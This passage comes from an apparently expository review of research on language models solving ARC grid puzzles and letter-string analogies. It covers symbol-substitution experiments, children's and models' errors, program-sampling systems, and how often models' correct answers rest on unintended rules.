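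Beger and colleagues ran a similar test on a far stronger model, GPT-5.2. In their main study, models sometimes built rules on the numerical value of a colour code, so the researchers suspected that the models had adapted to the digits. In an appendix, they replaced each digit with a symbol (0 became !, 1 became ?, 2 became &, and so on). They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks of ARC and ARC-AGI-2 in both forms, with the same prompt and medium reasoning effort, and ran everything twice.

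| Task set | Run | Digits | Signs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The fall on ARC is about 55 of the 400 tasks, or 14 points, far more than the difference of less than four points between two runs with the same symbols. The ARC-AGI-2 results are weaker evidence because chance alone could produce a fall of 5.7 points, which is about seven of the 120 tasks. However, scores fell in both ARC-AGI-2 runs, and the loss was a larger share of the score than on ARC.

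Beger and colleagues think GPT-5.2 has trained on so many ARC tasks in the standard digit code that it has overfitted, and part of its skill depends on the digits. If so, its scores with digits overstate how well it handles new puzzles. This is plausible, since Chollet and colleagues found ARC's colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning.

The fall could have other causes, including tokenisation, and the test doesn't separate them. The prompt writes each grid as an array with commas between the cells, and tokenisers often have single tokens for common pairs of punctuation marks, so a sign could merge with the comma next to it. An experimenter can check for tokenisation effects. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) replaced the keywords and operators of a programming language with characters from a rare script, then repeated the test with symbols that each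 took exactly one token, in case the tokeniser was splitting the rare characters into many pieces. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 8.4% with the rare script and 7.0% with the single-token symbols, so splitting did not cause the low accuracy. A similar control could be run on GPT-5.2, but its result can't be predicted from this one, which used a different model and task.

Another possibility is that GPT-5.2 is better at grids of digits in general. Rows and columns of numbers are more common in ordinary text and code than rows of punctuation marks. Punctuation marks also have other meanings in code, where an exclamation mark often means "not" and a hash often begins a comment. A model could therefore do better with digits even if it had never seen an ARC puzzle. In 2023, text-davinci-003 solved only about a tenth of the tasks, yet it lost a larger share of its score than GPT-5.2 when the symbols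 changed, so sensitivity to symbols doesn't require heavy training on ARC.

A better test of the overfitting explanation would be to shuffle the digits, so that 7 stands for black, 0 for red and so on. This would change the ARC colour code but keep the tokens familiar. If the score still fell by 14 points, unfamiliar tokens could not be the reason. Beger and colleagues tried only one set of symbols on one model, and they call the experiment preliminary.

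GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability after the change. Its scores of 63% and 67% with signs are close to the 64% that LeGris and colleagues found for people on the same task set, and people had three attempts and saw colours. The result therefore bears on how far to trust the last 14 points of a score, but gives little support to the idea that the model was only recalling ARC puzzles.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

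Researchers had already argued over changed symbols in letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 college students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. They tested text-davinci-003, the same model that solved 85 ARC tasks.

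Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such puzzles appear on the web, so the model's training data might have included similar ones. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and made some steps two letters long instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. Its scores held up only on sorting letters and removing a repeated letter, where the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle. The 121 students who took the same test kept scoring well.

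Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a made-up alphabet of signs. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' scores fell, most steeply with signs. People also did badly on puzzles that required more steps of generalisation, scoring 26% on those with three such steps, where GPT-4 scored 20%.

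These puzzles are a less clean test than ARC with new symbols because their answers depend on alphabetical order. If the alphabet is shuffled, a solver also has to find m in the printed list to see which letter comes after it. A person can do this at a glance.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the new puzzles require counting places in a list, which language models are known to do badly. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. They also tested a version that could write and run code, which it used to look up each letter's position. This version did about as well as people, solving 70 of 120 puzzles, and gave an accurate explanation whenever it was right. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

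The reply shows that the shuffled alphabet alone does not make GPT-4 fail, but it doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped on its own. The version with code also failed nine of ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. It assumed the step was one and never checked. Webb and colleagues attribute this to trouble with counting, but GPT-4 could also have failed to notice which relation mattered, and the dispute is about whether it can do that.

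In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested the lookup separately. They gave 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four language models the same easy puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of signs. The models were limited to answers of about a word or two, so they couldn't reason in writing.

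| Solver | Latin | Greek | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Children did no worse with signs than with letters, but every model did worse with signs. The researchers also asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble finding nearby symbols can't explain why its analogies got worse. It might explain Llama 3.1's errors, because that model did badly with signs on both tests.

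Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, which have no alphabet. The solver fills the missing cell of a three-by-three table whose rows and columns follow rules. When they replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out puzzles that depend on numerical order, GPT-4's score barely changed, from 81% to 79%. But when they moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people went from 72% to 77%. When the last cell is empty, the answer is the next item in the text, but elsewhere the model must also use items that come after the gap. These results fit a model that is good at continuing sequences, largely regardless of which symbols they contain.

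The strongest models can now solve most shuffled-alphabet puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each from the set by Webb and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort solved 99% of those with steps of one letter and 97% of those with steps of two. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 91% and 85%. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, solved 59% and 30%, the latter below the 51.5% that people scored in the earlier study.

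The test uses a single shuffled alphabet, and the puzzles have been public for years, so some of the success could come from training on them. Some of the failures may come from the scoring, because Long and colleagues accept only the expected answer. In puzzles where the solver must correct a letter that is out of order, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7% with steps of two. In the earlier test by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code got all 20 such puzzles wrong, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule.

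### Wrong answers that copy the input

The answers that models give when they miss the pattern are informative too. *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared the mistakes of children, adults and language models on ARC-like puzzles simple enough for a small child. Eight puzzles used three-by-three grids, and another eight used five-by-five grids with concepts from ConceptARC, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle had one demonstration. The people were science museum visitors aged 3 to 76. The models read the grids as digits, and both people and models had one attempt at each puzzle.

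| Solver | Simple puzzles | Concept puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–5 | 17% | – |
| Ages 6–8 | 50% | 56% |
| Ages 9–11 | 74% | 74% |
| Ages 12 and over | 80% | 65% |
| Language models, average | 33% | 12% |

Two raters sorted the errors into types without knowing whether each answer came from a person or a model. Copying a grid from the prompt was the most common error among children up to age eight, and it became rare in older groups. It was also one of the models' main errors. Of the copies, 76% were exact, and the rest differed by a few cells. On two of the simple puzzles, the models' most common response was to return the test input unchanged.

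A model that has found no rule may copy because repeating earlier text is the easiest way to continue a prompt. Copying is also a sensible guess on ARC, where much of the output often matches the input. Models and small children may therefore make the same mistake for different reasons.

The models' other typical mistake, rare in people, was to merge the grids in the prompt cell by cell, for instance by colouring every cell that had a colour in any of them. Sometimes they did arithmetic on the colour codes, as if purple (6) minus teal (4) made orange (2). This is possible only because the prompt encodes colours as numbers, and using signs or random tokens instead would rule it out. Older children and adults more often had the right idea but applied it wrongly, by moving a cell too far or forgetting to change its colour. Models seldom made such mistakes.

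The study's averages cover a mixed group of up to 26 models, mostly open models from 2023, some of them small. The weakest models relied most on copying and merging, while OpenAI's models were among the best and rarely copied. The children were tested in a noisy museum, and some parents helped them, so the scores for each age are approximate. The difference in the kinds of error between children and models is harder to attribute to these conditions, because a parent's help would not make a child's wrong answers near misses rather than merged grids.

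## Finding the rule and applying it

An ARC solver has to read the grids, find the rule, apply it to the test input and write out the result. A mistake at any step gives a wrong grid, and ARC scores all wrong grids the same. If a model often found the rule and then went wrong in the last two steps, its low score would be poor evidence about abstraction.

In 2023 experiments that tested finding a rule separately from applying it, GPT-4 was weak at both. It solved 17% of a sample of ARC tasks when it wrote the answer grids directly, and 19% when it was also given rules written by people. When it turned those rules into programs for a computer to run, it solved 45%.

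### Why a wrong grid doesn't show which step failed

In the puzzle from the first section, each shape moves down one row, so the green square should end up in the third and fourth rows. Suppose a model puts it in those rows but one column too far to the right. Four different mistakes can produce this same sixteen-digit grid. The model may have misread the square's position in the test input, inferred that shapes move diagonally, miscounted while applying the correct rule, or put a zero in the wrong place while writing out the rows.

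A model's explanation only partly shows whether it failed to find the rule or failed to apply it, because the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. Xu and colleagues, for instance, found correct grids with wrong explanations. A more reliable method is to do one of the steps for the model, either by giving it the rule or by having a computer apply the rule it proposes, and see how much the score changes.

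### Rules in words, then in code

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 tasks from the public training set, allowing one answer per test input. In the full method, GPT-4 first proposes 64 rules for a task in English and condenses them to eight. It then writes eight Python programs for each rule, and a computer runs them on the demonstrations. If no program for a rule reproduces every demonstration, GPT-4 receives the wrong outputs and error messages and revises its code, for up to three rounds. The program that fits the most demonstrations produces the answer.

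The researchers also ran versions that left out a step or gave it to a person.

| Source of the rule | Who or what applies it | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without stating it | GPT-4 | 17% |
| GPT-4, in words | GPT-4 | 19% |
| People, in words | GPT-4 | 19% |
| GPT-4, directly as a program | Computer | 23% |
| GPT-4, in words, condensed by GPT-4 | Computer | 30% |
| GPT-4, in words, chosen by a person | Computer | 33% |
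| People, in words | Computer | 45% |

Icecuber, the 2020 program that uses no language model, solved 43% of the same tasks.

A human annotator found at least one right rule among GPT-4's 64 proposals for 49 of the 100 tasks. This figure is generous to GPT-4 because it includes tasks on which only one of the 64 proposals was right. GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 33 of the 49 tasks, so it failed to find the rule on 51 tasks and failed to program a rule it had found on 16. In Tan and Motani's results, too, most failures (53 of 61) were due to a wrong rule.

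Some of the 51 failures may have come from misreading the grid. Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 could recognise lines, rectangles and symmetry but had trouble with containment, scaling, movement and very large grids. On 108 tasks from 1D-ARC, where each grid is a single row, the full method solved 73%, writing programs without first stating rules in words solved 61%, and answering directly solved 40%. 1D-ARC's rules are also simpler, so these scores may not be due only to easier reading.

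The annotator sometimes accepted loose rules as right. In one task, the solver cuts out a coloured shape and places two copies side by side in a 3×6 grid. The accepted rule described the shape as a two-by-two square with a missing corner, although two copies of that shape can't fill a 3×6 grid. The program still worked because it copied whatever non-black cells it found.

### Rules written by people

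The human rules came from LARC, a dataset described in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021). One person saw a task's demonstrations and wrote instructions. Another, who saw the instructions but not the demonstrations, tried to build the output for a new input. For 354 of the 400 training tasks (88%), at least one set of instructions led someone to the right grid. This shows that written instructions can contain enough information to solve most ARC tasks, though the 88% is not an average success rate.

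Even with human instructions, GPT-4 solved only 19% of the tasks when it had to write the grid itself, two points more than with no stated rule. On these tasks, finding every rule would have done little for its score as long as it had to write out the answers. Its 17% on direct answers is therefore weak evidence about how often it found the rule.

Running programs raised the score with human instructions to 45%. If the 100 tasks were typical of the 400, about 88 had instructions that a person could follow to solve them, so GPT-4 failed to turn at least 43 usable sets of instructions into a correct program. One of these tasks involved filling an irregular shape with an irregular pattern, which is hard even for a person to program. In another, the instructions mentioned a "color pattern" on the left, which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own description of the same task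 mentioned a 3×3 coloured square and led to a working program.

Instructions written for someone looking at a picture may not suit a model reading digits, so the human rules were not a perfect substitute for rules GPT-4 wrote itself. The experiment also didn't fully separate finding a rule from applying it, because the prompt for writing programs included the demonstrations, which GPT-4 could use to fill gaps in a vague rule. With the human instructions, GPT-4 solved 38% of the tasks without any revision, and 45% after revising its programs based on how they had failed.

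### When GPT-4 applies its own rules

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, separated finding a rule from applying it more cleanly. GPT-4 proposed five rules at a time, an interpreter program applied each one to the demonstrations, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds. The interpreter had no access to the demonstrations when it applied a rule to new inputs, so the rule had to contain everything needed for the answer.

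Qiu and colleagues used four sets of puzzles. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it learns to translate made-up words into sequences of colour names. In List Functions, it finds the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, and in Mini-ARC it works with small ARC-like grids. Each task has several new inputs, so they could report both the share of answers that were right and the share of tasks on which every answer was right.

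| Puzzles | Direct, answers right | Direct, tasks fully right | Rules and interpreter, answers right | Rules and interpreter, tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64% | 28% | 83% | 59% |
| MiniSCAN | 62% | 0% | 93% | 85% |
| List Functions | 65% | 40% | 71% | 61% |
| Mini-ARC | 33% | 14% | 19% | 15% |

When GPT-4 answered MiniSCAN directly, it got most answers right but never solved a whole task, which suggests that it was not applying one consistent rule. It usually got every answer right when it stated a rule and an interpreter applied that rule. Mini-ARC was the exception, since stating rules there lowered the share of right answers and left the share of fully solved tasks almost unchanged. GPT-4's main trouble with grids therefore seems to have been finding the rule.

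Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, apply the rules it had proposed. Its accuracy fell on all four sets. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks it got fully right fell from more than 80% to almost zero. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not eliminate the drop.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model proposes rules it cannot apply, and they describe this as a failure to understand its own rules. That may be too strong, because MiniSCAN's rules have to be applied repeatedly to their own results, and a solver that understands them can still lose track of the steps. They did not run every experiment on people, so we don't know how well people would apply the same written grammar. They also found that GPT-4 performed worse when the made-up words stood for other made-up words instead of colours, so part of the difficulty was with unfamiliar output.

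Later models are much better at applying a rule stated in words. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (Berman, 2025) describes replacing Python with plain English in a system that evolves candidate rules. The new version scored 79.6% on ARC, compared with 53.6% for the Python version the previous December. The underlying models had also improved, so the gain doesn't show that English is better than code, but a high score no longer required a computer to execute the rule exactly. However, o3 and other reasoning models still sometimes gave a correct rule with a wrong grid.

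### Sampling thousands of programs

Wang and colleagues wrote 64 programs per task. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000, as he explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The method depends on a simple fact about repeated attempts. If a proportion p of a model's programs is right, and the samples are independent, the chance that k samples contain at least one right program is

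1 − (1 − p)^k

If one program in 500 is right, 2,000 samples have a 1 − 0.998^2000, or about 98%, chance of including at least one right program. Three guesses without checking would succeed only 0.6% of the time. Checking makes the difference because the computer can run the programs on the demonstrations and discard nearly all of the 1,996 or so wrong ones.

More samples help on some tasks more than on others. If one program in 50,000 is right, 2,000 samples include a right one only 4% of the time. ARC tasks vary widely in difficulty, so each doubling of the samples mainly adds tasks on which right programs are about half as common as on those already solved. Greenblatt measured a gain of about three percentage points per doubling, or about ten for ten times as many samples.

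Greenblatt's first 5,000 or so programs per task solved 37% of 100 public evaluation tasks. He then took the 12 most promising failures for each unsolved task, showed GPT-4o what each program had produced, and asked for about 3,000 corrected versions in total. This raised the score to 50%. He estimated that sampling alone, with his best prompt, would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach the same score. The full system solved 72% of 100 easier training tasks.

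These figures are based on three guesses per task. ARC Prize reports 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per task. The public tasks may have been in GPT-4o's training data, but Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this explained much of the score. He first presented 50% as a record, then learned that an earlier system had done about as well on the same public set.

### The model's share and the search's share

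Whether this counts as abstraction by GPT-4o depends partly on how well the search would do without the model. Even if writing a program involved only two choices at each of 100 points, there would be about 10^30 possible programs, and thousands of random samples would almost certainly miss the right one. GPT-4o found a correct program within a few thousand attempts on about half the tasks, so it must have used information from the demonstrations.

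Greenblatt argued from this result that at least one of three claims must be false: that a score of 50% requires some learning on each task, that choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as that learning, and that language models never learn from a prompt. He rejected the third. Chollet, quoted in the comments on the post, classed the method as program synthesis, in which a neural network provides intuition to guide an exact search.

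Both sides agree that the model narrows the search a great deal, but they disagree about whether that is enough to count as learning the rule. GPT-4o proposed the right program but could not reliably pick it out from hundreds of wrong ones, which is a weaker ability than a person shows by solving the puzzle in one or two attempts.

Greenblatt's own work also contributed to the result. He spent about six days on the system, wrote examples of careful reasoning, and gave GPT-4o lists of connected shapes, their coordinates and the cells that change between input and output. These lists resemble the object lists that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4. He estimated that reaching 37% with the plainest prompt would have taken about 43,000 programs per task, compared with about 5,000 with the improved prompts.

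GPT-4o also had weaknesses that people don't. It could not extract cell colours from pictures of grids larger than 12×12, and its programs were often off by one row or column. Thousands of samples can compensate for such errors if they are random, so some of the search made up for poor reading and coding rather than missing ideas.

Later systems make it possible to vary the model and the search separately. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a search with no neural network that scored 13.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Adding a language model does not guarantee a better result. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes three months of work on program-writing models that ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set.

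With stronger models, the same kind of loop raises scores substantially. Imbue (2026) reports that evolving programs multiplied the ARC-AGI-2 score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop reached 95%. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports gains of 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 from agents that write and run code. These are the companies' own results on public tasks, which may have been in the models' training data. They still suggest that neither the model nor the loop does well alone, because the loop can only select from rules the model proposes, and without the loop the model often fails to use rules it could have proposed.

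### Frieder's agents and their training

Frieder's system, from December 2026, uses the same basic idea as Greenblatt's, with a much stronger model and far fewer independent guesses. Each agent tests its own programs, so it can see why one failed and try a different idea, whereas GPT-4o wrote most of Greenblatt's 8,000 programs without seeing the others.

The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a model that Frieder had altered in several ways before the test:

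- **Compression.** Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", parts of the network that handle only some tokens, and stored the remaining ones at three bits per weight. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, helped to preserve its ability.
- **Drafter.** A small additional model, trained on records of the agents at work, predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can write faster.
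- **Reinforcement learning.** One of the submissions that Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-2 used weights trained by reward on such records.

Frieder states that no weights were trained on the test games of ARC-AGI-3. In those games, the agents learned only through their context and through files where they recorded confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code. For ARC-AGI-2, the paper's abstract describes writing, testing and revising programs, but no training on the test puzzles. It does not specify whether the score of 87.22% came from the submission with reward-trained weights or the one without them.

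The model was apparently frozen during the ARC-AGI-2 test, but it was a general-purpose model that had been modified beforehand. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, not to any single component. The score is good evidence of what such a system can do, but much weaker evidence of what Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would do if given the puzzle in a prompt and asked to write the grid.

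### Wrong rules that fit every demonstration

All these systems check programs on the demonstrations because the test answer is hidden, but a program can pass that check and still be wrong. In both demonstrations of the small puzzle from the first section, the shape ends with its lowest cell on the third row. Both "move the shape down one row" and "lower the shape until it reaches the third row" therefore fit the demonstrations. The green square in the test already reaches the third row, so the first rule moves it and the second leaves it where it is.

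In an extreme case, a program could pass every check without containing a rule, by storing the demonstration inputs with their outputs and returning a blank grid for anything else. Revision can push a model towards such a program. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to patch a failing rule with an exception for one example instead of starting again. In one case, it first proposed removing the number 2 from a list, then changed this to removing 6 if the list contained one and otherwise removing 2. Their system also solved fewer MiniSCAN tasks with five proposals per round (85%) than with one (95%). They suggest that choosing the best fit to the demonstrations may have favoured rules that generalised less well.

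Wang and colleagues found only one task where programs that fitted all the demonstrations failed the test. But they tried at most a few hundred programs per task, and a larger search has more chances to find a wrong program that fits. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* treats how often fitting programs are right on the test input as just as important as finding programs that fit.

Researchers have used different ways to choose among programs that all pass. *CodeIt* (2024), a system that trains a language model to write ARC programs, selects the shorter one, on the assumption that short programs are more likely to generalise. This would reject the program that stores the demonstrations, and probably the third-row rule. Greenblatt took a majority vote among the outputs of the passing programs and excluded any output identical to the test input. That exclusion would also have removed the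 third-row rule's answer.

Voting picks the right answer only if the model proposes the intended rule more often than any other rule that fits the examples. Suppose one program in 500 follows the intended rule and one in 2,000 follows an unintended rule that also fits. Among 8,000 programs, about 16 will follow the intended rule and four the unintended one, so the right answer wins. If only one program in 8,000 follows the intended rule, the expected count is one against four, and the wrong answer wins. A second or third guess can still solve the task, provided that no other wrong answers have more votes.

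## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

An unintended rule can fit every demonstration and still give the right answer on the test input, so a correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver found. Researchers who study this problem distinguish performance, a system's test score, from competence, the general ability the test's designers want to measure.

Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to give both a rule and an output grid for ConceptARC puzzles. When the models read the puzzles as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with between 7% and 9% for people. When the models saw the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule more often than it produced the correct grid.

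### The models and their scores

The study first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in October 2026. It tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 test inputs. Each model had one attempt at each input and gave a rule in words, then the output grid as digits.

In the text version, the model read the grids as digits. In the picture version, it received one image with the demonstrations and another with the test input. The researchers ran both versions with and without Python access. They ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort, and gave Claude and Gemini 16,000 reasoning tokens, which they judged close to OpenAI's medium setting. They also reported scores for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, but did not examine its rules.

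| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People, first attempt | – | – | 73% | – |

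With text, o3 scores about four points higher than people. A score near 77% on 480 inputs has a standard error of about two points, so the two scores are close.

Claude's 60.2% is low partly because it often wrote the grid in a format the scoring program did not accept, for example with brackets around the rows or slashes between them. When Beger and colleagues accepted such answers, Claude's score rose to 72.5%, about the same as people's. Gemini's score did not change, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on how strict the format rules are.

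Python made little difference to o3's scores on text, but it raised its score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%. With pictures, o3 used most of its extra effort to run more code.

### How the researchers labelled the rules

The researchers compared each stated rule with the one ConceptARC's designers had written for the task, and gave it one of three labels:

- **Correct and intended:** the rule captures the abstraction the designers had in mind.
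- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations, but in some other way.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the demonstrations.

Beger and colleagues left a response unclassified if its rule was missing or too unclear to judge. They stress that they don't regard unintended rules as mistakes, only as a mismatch with the abstraction the task was designed to test.

One task from the "top and bottom" group shows how the labels work. The output is a copy of the input without its highest and lowest shapes. A person described this as removing "the topmost and bottom-most shapes", which is the intended rule. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a smaller study by Beger, Fu and colleagues that preceded the main one, o3 instead proposed deleting every coloured region that touches an edge of the grid. This rule gave the right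 grid for the test input but fails on two of the task's demonstrations, so it is incorrect even though the answer was right.

A correct but unintended rule for such a task might sort the shapes by colour code and delete the first and last. It would fit if the highest and lowest shapes in every demonstration also happened to come first and last in colour-code order. Recolouring one shape could break this rule but not the intended one.

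In a second example from the smaller study, the grid contains coloured shapes nested inside one another, and the output lists their colours from the outermost to the innermost. o3's rule was to list the colours by how many cells they fill, from most to fewest. That usually gives the same order, because an outer frame tends to have more cells than whatever is inside it. But a 7×7 frame one cell thick has 24 cells and a solid 5×5 square inside it has 25, so o3's rule would put those two colours in the wrong order.

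One member of the team labelled each rule and a second member reviewed the label. They settled doubtful cases by discussion. To check how reliable the labelling was, four annotators separately labelled the same 192 rules, taken from 48 test inputs. On average, a pair of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most rules fall under one label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

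κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies that c was about 49%. The annotators' agreement was therefore about 70% of the way from chance to perfect. These labels are reliable enough to show a difference such as 27% against 9%, but not to compare models that differ by a percentage point or two.

### Rules given with the text puzzles

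The researchers labelled o3's rules in every setting, but Claude's and Gemini's only in the runs with Python. The table gives the results for text puzzles at medium effort with Python, as percentages of each group of answers.

| Solver | Grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Right | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
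| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People (pictures) | Right | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 | Wrong | 9.4 | 52.1 | 35.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong | 5.8 | 25.3 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong | 29.6 | 20.8 | 36.1 | 13.4 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 28% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Without Python, o3's share was about 32%.

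The human share of unintended or incorrect rules depends on the 19% of human rules that the researchers could not classify. Excluding them raises the share to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because 91% of the classified human rules were the intended ones. Still, people who reached the answer by luck or a vague hunch may well have written vague explanations, so the true share could be somewhat above 9%.

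o3 loses its lead over people when only correct grids that came with the intended rule are counted. By that measure, o3 succeeded on 55% of all test inputs. People succeeded on at least 54%, and on about 66% if their unclassified rules were like the classified ones.

Claude looks better when judged by its stated rules than by its grids. Counting both correct and incorrect grids, it stated the intended rule on about 57% of the inputs, the same as o3, although its grid accuracy was 20 points lower. Gemini stated the intended rule on 46%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate competence on text puzzles. This clearly holds for o3 and Gemini, whose accuracy was well above the rate at which they stated the intended rule. Claude's accuracy, 55%, was slightly below that rate.

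Across the three models, the published percentages imply that about 89% of answers with an intended rule had the right grid (686 of 772), compared with about 51% of answers with an unintended rule (158 of 312). Part of the difference may come from difficulty, because a hard puzzle can lead to both an unintended rule and a badly drawn grid. But we would also expect a difference if rules that fit the demonstrations by coincidence often fail on a new input.

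### What the unintended rules look like

Some unintended rules depended on the digits that stand for colours. In a task from the "above and below" group, o3's rule was to find the cells with the largest colour number and overwrite the cells above them that had the other colour. The rule fitted both demonstrations because the colour that was spatially out of place also happened to have the larger number, but it would fail if the two colours were swapped.

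Others used a feature that correlated with the intended concept. In one task, shapes overlap as if stacked, and the solver has to pick the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle containing them. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. A 5×5 square with a 3×3 square covering its middle has a density of 16/25, or 0.64, while the small square has a density of 1. But if a thin plus sign lay on top of a 9×9 square, the plus sign would have the lower density and the rule would pick the wrong shape. Claude's rule would have worked on the other test inputs for this task, so even three test inputs per task don't always expose a shortcut.

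In a "complete shape" task, o3's rule was to delete the most frequent colour. The intended rule uses a grey template to complete a coloured shape, and grey happened to be the most frequent colour in each demonstration. In an "extract objects" task, o3 gave a five-step procedure for trimming every row and column to its shortest repeating unit. The procedure isolated one copy of the repeated pattern without using the idea of an object.

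Some tasks have so few plausible outputs that a solver can be right by luck. In one "horizontal and vertical" task, the answer is a cyan line at the top or on the right, depending on the orientation of the coloured shapes. o3 instead based its choice on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. A rule like this gives the right answer about half the time.

Some labels are disputable. In a task about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule changed a magenta cell to black if it was next to a black area that reached the grid's border. Beger and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for containment. But an empty area that connects to the border is outside any closed shape, so the rule comes close to a formal definition of "outside". It is less natural than what a person would say, but unlike a rule about colour numbers, it would work on many new grids.

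When puzzles were given as text, about 30% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, on average across concepts. The share was highest in "top and bottom, 3D" (71%), "clean up" (52%) and "horizontal and vertical" (45%). In "top and bottom, 3D", which uses stacked shapes, few of the models' rules mentioned depth. A flat grid of digits shows depth poorly, which may explain why models used features such as density instead.

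The small number of demonstrations also makes such rules possible. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples per task, it solved all ten test inputs on only 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, this rose to 58%. Three examples can therefore be too few for a system to find the right rule, though the result doesn't show how much extra demonstrations would help o3, because the network wasn't a frozen language model.

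### Words for objects and words for cells

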